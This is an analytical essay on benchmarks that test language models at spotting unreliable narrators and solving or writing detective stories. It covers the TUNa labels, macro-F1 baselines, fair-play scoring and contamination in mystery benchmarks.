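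Brei and colleagues tested six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 medium, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. In the zero-shot version, a model received the definitions and the text, and had to answer with a single letter. In the few-shot versions, it also saw one or three examples of each label. They then trained the four open-weight models further on 373 of the fiction excerpts, some of which they set aside for development. They tested every model on the other 126 excerpts and all the real-world texts.

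They also tried curriculum learning, training a model on easy examples before hard ones. To rank the examples, they had a language model count how many traits of each label a text had. If it found two clown traits and one pícaro trait in the passage about Mr Pell, the passage would have two candidate labels. They treated texts with fewer candidate labels as easier and trained the models on the easier half first.

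This ranking puts texts with no traits of any unreliable type first, because they have no candidates. In the training data, 178 of the 373 narrators are reliable on the character type task and 301 on the second viewpoint task. If the language model's counts matched the annotators' labels, the easy half would contain almost only reliable narrators. Curriculum learning still beat ordinary training in eight of twelve comparisons, though once by only 0.02 points.

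### How the scores compare with guessing

Brei and colleagues report macro F1, which weights all labels equally however rare they are. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the texts with that label that the model finds. The two combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of these values over all the labels, multiplied by 100. In the fiction test set, for example, 112 of the 126 narrators are labeled reliable for the second viewpoint task. A program that always answered "reliable" would be right 89% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 31.4, because its F1 would be 0.94 for "reliable" and zero for the other two labels.

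A program could do better without reading the texts by guessing each label as often as it occurs. If a fraction q of the texts have a label, about q of the program's guesses of that label are correct, and it finds about q of the texts that have it, so precision, recall and F1 are all about q. The fractions for the k labels add up to 1, so the average F1 is about 1/k. No other way of guessing blindly has a higher expected score.

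The next table compares these baselines with the models. All figures are averages over the four kinds of text. The first column of scores shows the result of always answering "present" for verbal tics and "reliable" for the other tasks.

| Task | Same answer every time | Best blind guessing | o3-mini, zero-shot | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tics (2 labels) | 40.5 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 63.9 |
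| Second viewpoint (3 labels) | 25.8 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 35.8 |
| Character type (5 labels) | 11.1 | 20.0 | 18.5 | 30.8 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the best scores for verbal tics and character type, after seeing one example of each label. Phi-3 medium had the best score for second viewpoint, after training on fiction. (Brei and colleagues' summary table gives o3-mini 16.7 for character type, but that is its score on hotel reviews alone.)

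The best scores overstate how well the models typically did, because each is the highest of 26 combinations of model and method. On the second viewpoint task, only four of the 26 beat the best blind-guessing strategy, and the highest score was just 2.4 points above it. The models did better on verbal tics, where 17 combinations beat this baseline, and on character type, where 13 did.

Measured by how far the best model got from blind guessing towards a perfect score, the hardest task was second viewpoint, which means working out whether another character contradicts the narrator. The model covered 4% of that distance on second viewpoint, 14% on character type and 28% on verbal tics. Brei and colleagues conclude that character type is hardest because it has the lowest scores, but its scores would be lower anyway because it has the most labels. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic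 Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, repeats their conclusion and infers that the most demanding form of unreliability depends on knowledge from outside the text. However, the evidence needed for second viewpoint is in the text.

This ranking is also uncertain because some labels are very rare. Only two hotel reviewers have the label "same unreliable character over time", so a model's score on the reviews depends heavily on those two texts. Brei and colleagues report margins of error of about two points for most scores, but calculated them from five runs of each model on the same texts. Running a model five times on a hundred reviews gives less information than running it once on five hundred, so the real margins are probably wider.

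Some models had apparently stopped distinguishing reliable narrators from unreliable ones. After training, BERT, a small language model from 2018, averaged 25.8 on the second viewpoint task and 11.1 on the character type task, exactly the scores it would get by always answering "reliable". Mistral 7B also matched that baseline on the second viewpoint task after ordinary training.

Surprisingly, o3-mini, the only model tested that reasons before it answers, did worse than blind guessing on every task. It may have applied a stricter standard than the annotators. Brei and colleagues' error analysis mentions cases where a model identified a verbal tic but treated it as too weak to make the narrator unreliable. They count this as a mistake because the definition requires only one tic, though it may be a sensible way to judge whether to trust someone.

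Other errors are harder to defend. Models predicted that another character would contradict the narrator when none had, or treated narrators who contradicted themselves as if another character had contradicted them. They also tended to label narrators as madmen for describing emotions. Three open-weight models labelled male narrators correctly more often than female ones. This could be bias, or men and women may have tended to narrate different kinds of text, some of which were much harder to label than others.

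### Does training on fiction help with real life?

Brei and colleagues conclude that models can apply what they learn from fiction to ordinary writing, because after training on fiction, Llama 3.1 8B did reasonably well on real-world texts compared with fiction. But some real-world texts were easier even before that training, when the model scored 58.5 for verbal tics in hotel reviews and 45.2 in fiction.

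A fairer test is how much training changed each score. The table shows the difference between the curriculum learning and zero-shot scores, first on fiction excerpts and then on average across blogs, Reddit posts and reviews.

| Model | Verbal tics | Second viewpoint | Character type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.3 / +6.6 | +18.4 / +7.4 | +9.2 / −1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +8.8 / −6.9 | +16.0 / +0.5 | −6.4 / −7.8 |
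| Mistral 7B | −0.3 / −1.3 | +9.9 / +12.3 | +10.7 / +9.0 |
| Phi-3 medium | +1.6 / −8.9 | +11.0 / −7.5 | +3.3 / −4.5 |

Training on fiction raised the score on fiction in ten of the twelve cases, but the score on real-world texts in only five. On real-world texts, it helped Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral with some of the three tasks and made Phi-3 worse at all of them.

Differences in how often the labels occur could also explain these results, so they don't necessarily mean that unreliable narrators in fiction sound different from unreliable people. Annotators found verbal tics in 48% of the fiction excerpts used for training, but in 87% of the Reddit posts. On the second viewpoint task, 81% of the narrators in the training excerpts were reliable, compared with 28% on Reddit. A model that learned to label most narrators reliable would use that label too often on Reddit, where the posts describe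 quarrels.

The scores for individual labels support this explanation. After curriculum learning, Llama 3.1 8B scored an F1 of 57 for reliable narrators on the character type task, about the same as if it had called every narrator reliable. Its F1 for the four unreliable types ranged from 11 to 16.

### What the labels measure

The annotators' fairly high agreement shows that they could apply the definitions consistently, but the definitions may still fail to identify people whose accounts one should doubt.

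Verbal tics are the clearest problem. TUNa classes a witness as unreliable if she says "I don't remember what he was wearing", even though admitting the limits of her knowledge is a reason to trust the rest of her account. One of the examples that models saw before answering comes from a narrator who regrets that he lost the notes and pictures he had carefully collected and has to write from memory. He sounds like a conscientious witness, but his label is "verbal tics present". In another example, a traveller shouts at someone on a wharf because one of her two trunks is missing. The annotator noted a defensive tone and a digression, but neither is a reason to doubt that she had two trunks.

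Hansen himself warns against treating such signs as proof. He says they prompt readers to consider whether a narrator is trustworthy, but readers must also reject the narrator's version of events before calling the narrator unreliable. He gives two films as examples. In *Vanilla Sky*, a man sees the woman he loves turn into someone else and seems to be losing his mind, but he is living in a faulty computer simulation and has described his experience correctly. In *A Beautiful Mind*, the mathematician John Nash seems to be living an ordinary, coherent life until the film reveals that some of the people in it are hallucinations. Judging by verbal tics, a reader would wrongly call the first man unreliable and Nash reliable.

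A contradiction shows that something may be wrong without showing who is wrong. Brei and colleagues acknowledge this with an example in which the narrator thinks he has received a good offer and overhears a judge calling the people who made it scammers. They point out that the reader doesn't know which of the two understands the situation better, but the narrator is still the one labeled unreliable.

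Some of the contradictions aren't about facts. In one review, a guest complains of weak coffee, a hard mattress and slow laundry at a hotel a friend had recommended. The annotators labelled the friend's recommendation as a contradiction by another character. But the friend may have liked a firm mattress, or stayed before the renovation the guest mentions. The review gives no reason to doubt the guest's account of his own stay.

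The definition in the models' prompt was also narrower than the one in the paper. It counted a contradiction only if the narrator had already shown at least one verbal tic or similar sign. A model that followed it strictly could call a narrator reliable when an annotator using the paper's definition would not. Some of the models' poor results on this task could therefore be due to the prompt.

The character-type labels can have even less to do with reliability. In one blog post, the writer's family has decided to withdraw life support from a 95-year-old grandfather, and the writer wonders how the grandmother can bear to say goodbye. The correct answer is "madman", because the emotions are strong. In a review, a guest warns that the "free breakfast" in a package deal was a cup of coffee and a biscuit or two. The correct answer is "pícaro", because the annotator detected "clever vibes". Both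 writers may well be telling the truth, but a model that called them reliable would be marked wrong.

These are only a few of the 817 texts, and Brei and colleagues chose them to illustrate the categories. Other examples fit better, such as a passage from *Huckleberry Finn* labelled "naïf", in which Huck feels he has done wrong by not giving up Jim, an escaped slave. Readers do need to distrust Huck's judgement there, because he was right to protect Jim.

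Another difficulty is that the excerpts are short. Many narrators seem reliable until a late revelation, so an excerpt from the early chapters would contain no evidence against them. Annotators following their instructions would then have to label the narrator "reliable", which means only that they found nothing suspicious in those few sentences. Brei and colleagues acknowledge that their texts are short and suggest that later researchers try whole stories or books.

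For famous books, a language model may be able to draw on more than the excerpt it is given. The paper's examples include passages from *Moll Flanders* and *Tristram Shandy* as well as *Huckleberry Finn*, and a model will have been trained on these novels and a good deal of criticism about them. If it recognises the passage, it can use what critics say about the narrator instead of the clues in the excerpt. Annotators with English degrees could do the same, despite their instructions. This would tend to raise scores on fiction, so it is harder to blame the low scores on the missing pages.

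The labels make more sense as a guide to how a narrator sounds. Brei and colleagues write that they are interested in narrators who "sound unreliable", and they want to help, among others, a writer who wonders how her cover letter will come across. A tool that pointed out hedging, excuses and digressions would help her even if every word she wrote was true. A detective reading a statement would need a different tool, because one trained on TUNa could make him suspicious of a hesitant but honest witness and would not have been trained on liars, whom Brei and colleagues excluded based on their reading of Booth.

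### Who sees the events, and who can be trusted

Models have done much better at the related task of identifying whose perspective a passage takes, which literary scholars call its focalization. For example, "The footsteps stopped outside her door" takes the perspective of the woman in the room, although she isn't telling the story. Rebecca Hicke and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o labelled the focalization of short literary excerpts about as well as trained annotators did.

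The two results aren't directly comparable, partly because Brei and colleagues tested only the smaller GPT-4o mini. The tasks also require different information. A reader can recognise that the woman hears the footsteps from the sentence and perhaps a few around it, but deciding whether to believe her requires knowing what else could have made the noise, what state she is in and whether the rest of the story supports her. A model can therefore be good at working out who perceives an event but poor at judging whether that person perceived it correctly.

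Trained annotators often disagreed about focalization, which made human performance easier for models to match. On TUNa, the annotators agreed fairly well with one another, but the models were far from agreeing with them.

Few other benchmarks address either question. In *NarraBench*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) list fifty tasks involved in understanding a narrative and estimate that existing benchmarks cover about 27% of them. They found 78 candidate benchmarks, but only 39 had openly available data. Nineteen of the benchmarks they matched to tasks concern the content of a story, such as its characters and plot. Only two concern its narration, both of which test dialogue, and they found none for focalization.

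None of Hamilton and colleagues' fifty tasks is to decide whether the narrator can be trusted. Some come close, such as inferring the author's intent or noticing that the narrative withholds key information. Noticing the gap might lead a reader to suspect the narrator of under-reporting, but Hamilton and colleagues include this task as a test of suspense. Their list of open benchmarks also leaves out TUNa, although Brei and colleagues had published it three months earlier.

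Hamilton and colleagues also criticise how most benchmarks score answers. They distinguish questions with one correct answer from questions on which readers reasonably differ, and found that all but two of the benchmarks treated every question as the first kind. For a question such as why a character acted as he did, they would prefer to compare a model's answers with the range of answers people give. TUNa could be scored this way if it included the annotators' original labels as well as the ones they settled on. A model that called Mr Pell's landlord a pícaro would then get some credit if one of the annotators had also done so.

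### Newer models and satirical news

The newest model with published results on TUNa is o3-mini, from January 2025. The closest thing to a test of newer models is *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026), which applies TUNa's four character types to satirical news. It uses 500 articles from the Australian website *The Betoota Advocate* and 500 from the American website *The Onion*.

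Satire of this kind has the structure Booth described. The article reports something absurd seriously, and the reader is meant to see that its author thinks the opposite. One article solemnly announces that a woman has paused her scrolling to declare that she will read twenty books this year. Gupta and colleagues asked models to choose the narrator's type, describe what the narrator claims, work out what the implied author believes, and explain how the difference between them creates the satire.

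Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each choice of type was well justified. On *Betoota* articles, it accepted 95% of the choices made by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. It accepted between 25% and 46% of the choices made by each of the four small open-weight models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The GPT-5.6 models scored far higher than any model did on TUNa, but their task was easier. They didn't have to decide whether the narrator was unreliable, because the prompt stated that he or she was and "reliable" wasn't one of the choices. There were also no correct answers to compare with, so a model could succeed by giving a persuasive reason for any of the four types. Three people who judged 24 of Llama 3.1 8B's choices agreed poorly with one another (0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement). On average they accepted 70% of the choices, while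 Gemini accepted 44%.

The small models' labels depended more on the model than on the article. Llama 3.1 8B labeled the narrator a naïf in 354 of the *Betoota* articles and 411 of those from *The Onion*. Mistral 7B labeled most of the narrators in the same articles madmen. The TUNa experiments also used both models, so similar biases may have affected their scores there.

Asking about the narrator improved the small models' explanations of the satire. But Gupta and colleagues also tried a prompt with the same four steps and none of the terms from literary theory, and it improved the explanations even more in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from working through the problem in stages. The TUNa prompts told models to answer with a letter and no explanation, so every model except o3-mini had to answer without working through the problem first. Some of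 them might have scored higher if they could first have written down what the narrator claims and what the rest of the text suggests.

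## Stories built to mislead the reader

Brei and colleagues left deliberate deceivers out of TUNa, but detective fiction depends on deception. Mystery writers have to hide the culprit until the end while giving readers enough evidence for the solution to seem fair. A narration full of false statements would make the solution seem unfair, so writers mostly mislead readers with true ones.

### Deceiving with true statements

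The best-known example is *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926). Its narrator, Dr James Sheppard, helps the detective Hercule Poirot investigate the murder of Ackroyd, who was Sheppard's neighbour and patient. Poirot eventually shows that Sheppard is the murderer.

Sheppard deceives the reader mainly by omission. He writes that a letter reached Ackroyd at twenty to nine, and that he left Ackroyd at ten to nine with the letter still unread. Both statements are true, but he doesn't mention that he stabbed Ackroyd in between.

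Emphasis helps to hide the gap. Witnesses hear Ackroyd's voice later that evening, so the investigation concentrates on where everyone was after that. They had actually heard a dictaphone, an early recording machine, which Sheppard had set up to give himself an alibi. Christie buries a clue to this trick, a moved chair in Ackroyd's study, among other details. Few readers will guess that the chair was hiding the dictaphone. She also supplies a false suspect, Ackroyd's stepson Ralph Paton, who is innocent but needs money, has secretly married and disappears after the murder.

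A fact-checking system with a complete record of what happened in Ackroyd's house would still pass Sheppard's sentences about the letter and his departure, because they match the record. Readers wrongly conclude that nothing important happened in those ten minutes. The book contains no such statement, but they assume that a narrator would mention a murder. Sheppard does lie to other characters, but his narration accurately reports what he told them. Searching for contradictions, as players do in *Ace Attorney*, wouldn't expose the gap either, because leaving out an event doesn't contradict anything.

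To suspect Sheppard, a reader has to ask what he could have left out, and whether his guilt would explain details such as the chair. The gap in his account is weak evidence on its own, because every narrator leaves out nearly everything that happens.

### A formal account of fair play

Detective writers say that a mystery plays fair if readers have a real chance of solving it but the answer isn't obvious. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2026) expresses this idea mathematically by treating a reader as a probability distribution over the suspects, which changes from paragraph to paragraph. A "gullible" reader takes the most obvious clues at face value, while a "brilliant" reader draws the best possible conclusion from all the clues so far. In a fair mystery, the gullible reader grows more confident about the wrong suspect while the brilliant one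 grows more confident about the culprit, and the reveal then explains the clues.

For example, suppose a miller's doctor has murdered him, and the other suspects are the miller's nephew and housekeeper. The table shows the probability each reader assigns to the doctor's guilt and to the nephew's. The remaining probability goes to the housekeeper.

| Paragraph | What the reader learns | Gullible: doctor | Gullible: nephew | Brilliant: doctor | Brilliant: nephew |
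|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The miller is dead, and there are three suspects | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | The nephew, who has debts, has disappeared | 20% | 60% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | Someone moved a chair while the doctor was alone in the room | 10% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| 4 | The nephew had secretly married | 5% | 90% | 80% | 7% |
| 5 | The doctor confesses | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The brilliant reader follows Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds on each suspect by how likely the new clue would be if that person were guilty. The odds on the doctor, the nephew and the housekeeper start at 1 : 1 : 1.

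- The nephew is twice as likely to disappear if he is guilty, so the odds become 1 : 2 : 1.
- The chair is six times as likely to have moved if the doctor is guilty, which makes them 6 : 2 : 1.
- The marriage gives the nephew an innocent reason to hide. If such a discovery is only a quarter as likely when he is guilty, the odds become 6 : ½ : 1, and the doctor's share is 6 ÷ 7.5, or 80%.

The gullible reader ignores the chair and thinks that a man with a new wife has even more need of money.

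To measure how far a reader is from the truth, one can take −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the reader gives to the real culprit. (Wagner and colleagues' full version averages over all the ways the story might still end.) A reader with no idea gives each suspect a third, which scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. By paragraph 4 the gullible reader scores 4.32 bits, which is worse than having no idea, and the brilliant reader scores 0.32. This gives three quantities:

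- surprise, or how far the story has misled the gullible reader: 4.32 − 1.58 = 2.74
- coherence, or how much the clues have told the brilliant reader: 1.58 − 0.32 = 1.26
- the gap between the two readers: 4.32 − 0.32 = 4.00

Wagner and colleagues prove that the sum of surprise and coherence can't exceed the gap. This follows almost directly from their definitions, because the 1.58 cancels when surprise and coherence are added, but it explains why fair play is hard to achieve. If a single reader interprets every clue perfectly, the gap is zero, so informative clues make this kind of surprise impossible. The result also implies that longer stories are harder to keep fair, because as the clues add up, either each one must reveal very little or the misdirection must get stronger.

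Real readers can experience both surprise and coherence because they change how they read. Before the reveal they may read like the gullible reader, and afterwards they reinterpret the chair as the brilliant reader did. Wagner and colleagues call the difference between these readings the "hindsight gap". They warn that readers may feel in hindsight that they could have solved a mystery, even when the clues never pointed to the answer.

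### Mysteries written by models

Wagner and colleagues used this framework to test whether models can write fair mysteries. They had 13 models write whodunits one paragraph at a time. Each story had 25 paragraphs, a culprit and a prominent false suspect. OpenAI's o3-mini then played the gullible reader. Its instructions were to judge the events as real and ignore what a writer might intend, so its wrong guesses don't show that it is easily misled.

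The researchers couldn't observe a brilliant reader directly, so they used a "know-it-all" reader that knows how the author tends to write. To simulate it, they stopped each story at several points, had the same model write up to 20 continuations, and counted how often each suspect turned out to be guilty.

The fair-play score is the share of paragraphs at which the stronger reader's top guess is correct, minus the same share for the gullible reader. In the story of the miller, only the brilliant reader's top guess is correct at paragraphs 3 and 4, so the score is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. Twenty people also read some of the stories and guessed the culprit after each paragraph, and their guesses were used to calculate a second score with people as the stronger reader. They then rated how fair each story was, from 1 to 5.

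| Stories by | Surprise | Fair play, know-it-all reader | Fair play, human readers | Fairness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80 | 0.43 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.23 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2.4 |
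| Christie (Poirot) | 0.64 | not tested | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| Conan Doyle (Holmes) | 0.34 | not tested | 0.07 | 3.9 |

Newer models weren't consistently better. Llama 3.3 70B scored far below the older Llama 3.1 70B, and in six of its ten stories, the all-knowing reader's advantage was too small for the story to count as fair. Across 100 stories, surprise and coherence were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.095).

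The know-it-all scores are upper bounds, because that reader can identify a culprit from the model's habits without using any clues. Gemini 1.5 Pro named its culprit Blackwood in nine out of ten stories. The setup may also have made the task harder than ordinary writing, because models that reasoned before each paragraph had no access to their earlier reasoning and could easily lose track of a plan for the clues.

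The score may not measure what readers mean by fairness. When it was based on human readers, Llama 3.1 70B scored slightly higher than Christie, but people rated its stories much less fair. The Holmes stories scored low but received a high fairness rating. Overall, the human-based score had a correlation of only 0.25 with the fairness ratings.

Some of the answers for the published stories are also questionable. In "The Man with the Twisted Lip", the beggar Hugh Boone is the missing Neville St Clair in disguise. The study counts Boone as the right answer and St Clair as a wrong one, so a reader who saw through the disguise could lose credit. Poirot's case of the missing Mr Davenheim has the same problem. Wagner and colleagues noticed that people did worse than the gullible reader on the Boone story. They suggest that people expected a twist and dismissed the obvious suspect, but the choice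 of answers may also have lowered the scores.

Wagner and colleagues use *Roger Ackroyd* to illustrate their theory but didn't include it in the experiment. The published stories in the experiment have Watson or Poirot's friend Hastings as narrator, and neither is ever the culprit. The results therefore don't show whether any reader, human or simulated, would come to suspect the narrator.

### When the model already knows the solution

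A model that names Sheppard may have detected what he left out, or it may have learned the solution from a plot summary during training, which is a form of contamination. Contamination matters especially for detective fiction, because a model can answer correctly by recalling a single name, without any of the reasoning that the test is supposed to measure.

Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, asked three OpenAI models to name the culprits in a collection of old mystery novels and stories, including *Roger Ackroyd*. GPT-4 Turbo was right 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and GPT-4o mini 74.1%. Gupta acknowledges that the models had probably seen the stories, along with notes and blog posts about them. Gupta also doesn't describe cutting off the endings, so the models may have read the detective's explanation before answering.

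Gupta changed the characters' names to reduce the effect of memory. According to the results section, accuracy fell when all the names in a story were swapped, but it was higher when the characters had names from *Harry Potter*, Hollywood or Bollywood. According to the abstract, however, widely recognised names lowered accuracy.

If the results section is right, memory could explain the pattern. If Sheppard and Paton swap names, a model that remembers "Sheppard did it" will accuse the innocent stepson, now called Sheppard. If Sheppard is renamed Ron Weasley, the remembered name matches no one, and the model has to use the text. But the text may still contain the solution, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the model had detected the deception.

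Another problem is that the answer key lists John Straker as the culprit in "Silver Blaze", although he is the dead man. Holmes reveals that a horse killed him in self-defence. Straker had been plotting against the horse, so he is a culprit in one sense, but a model that correctly identified his killer would not match the key.

An older benchmark, *DetectiveQA* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2024), dealt with the endings. The researchers wrote 1,200 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and English detective novels that give the reader the same evidence as the detective. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. They cut off each text before the answer appeared, and the texts averaged 118,000 tokens, about the length of a full novel. In a second test, the models received only the title, the author and the question.

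| Model | Correct with the text | Correct with title and author only | Detective's reasoning steps given, with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 82% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74% | 43% | 27% |
| KimiChat | 64% | 45% | 28% |
| o1-mini | 61% | 42% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 39% | 21% |

Several models scored well above 25% without seeing any of the novel, either because they remembered it or because some wrong options were easy to rule out. Claude 3 Opus did much better with the text than without it, which suggests it got most of its answers from reading. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the text, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty with texts over 100,000 tokens.

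But the title-only test can underestimate contamination. A model that can't give a book's ending from the title alone might still recall it while reading the earlier chapters, just as a person may remember an ending halfway through rereading. Cutting off the last chapters doesn't prevent this.

For the final column, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 count how many steps of the detective's reasoning appeared in each model's explanation. Even Claude 3 Opus included only 37% of them. Some of the missing steps may have been unnecessary, but the column is still a useful check on the others because a model could have chosen the right option from memory or by elimination. All these models are old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

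### Newer mysteries

More recent models have done well on short detective cases. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game in which evidence arrives in stages and players answer open-ended questions. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of a human comparison group to about the top 5%. Roughly half of this improvement came from steady progress between releases, and the rest from models trained to reason. Models still did worse on the longer cases, which had only about 4,000 words. The game was already on sale, so its cases weren't secret, but the result is a reason not to treat the *DetectiveQA* scores as a limit.

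*WORTH Benchmark* (2026) avoids famous solutions by using two original Chinese mysteries from Zou and Xu's own story studio. The writers planned the key clues first, then made them inconspicuous. In one story, a man appears to hurt his left leg in a fight and afterwards walks with a crutch under his left arm, though people normally hold a crutch on the side opposite the injury. He is faking the injury and needs the crutch for something else, but the fight seems to explain why he has it.

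Zou and Xu tested models on two stories in August 2026. The models read each whole story with its sentences numbered, chose the sentences they considered key clues, and named everyone involved in the killing. Six models read the first story five times each, and eight models read the second story five times each. Of the 70 runs, 67 gave answers that Zou and Xu could score.

Models that found more key sentences didn't reliably make better accusations. In the first story, GPT-5.6 Sol found the most key sentences, an average of 3.4 out of 12, but named only 0.8 of the three people involved. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 2.2, yet it named 1.6 of the three and never accused anyone innocent.

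The second story has nine candidates, three of them guilty. In 31 of the 37 scorable runs, the models accused the same three innocent people. Sixteen runs named exactly those three, and the other 15 named additional people. One of the three was Jia Changgeng, whom the writers had made look especially suspicious. Of the 15 runs that identified at least one guilty person, 13 also accused him.

The models also seemed to choose evidence of guilt over evidence of innocence. In 25 runs they chose a sentence that cast suspicion, but they never chose the sentence next to it, which provided an alibi. Only six runs included the sentence about the crutch, and all six correctly accused the man who used it. The models submitted their clues and accusations together, so there is no way to tell whether the crutch led them to accuse him or they already suspected him.

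Nearly all the models made errors, but the wording of the question, rather than the writers' misdirection, may have caused some of them. Two of the three innocent people, the father and Director Huang, do share responsibility for the killing in the first story, which the second story revisits. The models were asked to name the "homicide participants" without being told which deaths this meant, and Zou and Xu acknowledge that some answers discussed both cases. Some of the accusations may therefore have been correct for the earlier death, though this wouldn't explain why the models accused Jia.

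The contrast between the two neighbouring sentences has other possible explanations too. The alibi covers the person only "most of the time", so it is weak evidence. The prompt called for sentences relevant to motive, method or the identity of the participants, so a model could have considered the alibi without listing it, especially with a limit of 20 sentences.

The clue scores depend on what the writers counted as a clue. All 37 runs chose a sentence describing how one victim died and whose footprints led to the body. The sentence earned no points because the writers considered it the puzzle the clues were meant to solve. But at least one model reasonably used it to rule out suicide.

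Two stories from one studio can't establish how models handle misdirection in general. Zou and Xu have thousands of scores from people who played the stories as online games, but haven't yet prepared them for comparison. Those scores matter because a good mystery is supposed to mislead most of its readers, so the models' errors may be no worse than people's. Contamination is much less likely than with a classic, but Zou and Xu can't rule it out, because the second story had been online for over a week when the models read it, and the first went online the same day as its tests.

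*WORTH Benchmark* also doesn't test whether models can recognise a deceptive narrator, because the prompt told them the narrator was reliable and they needn't consider deceit. The narrator of the first story is one of the three correct answers, since he unknowingly helped to cause the death. No model named him in any of the 30 runs. In some runs, the model noticed what he had done but treated him as an innocent tool rather than a "participant", which is a reasonable reading of the word. With the same instruction, a model reading *Roger Ackroyd* would have to trust Sheppard and accuse someone else.

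Zou and Xu plan to change key evidence in their stories so that the correct answer also changes. The same method could test whether a model can detect a guilty narrator. Two versions of an unpublished story would differ only in a few details, such as whether a chair has moved, that make the narrator guilty in the first and innocent in the second. A model that always trusts narrators would fail the first, and a model that has learned from Christie to suspect every narrator would fail the second.
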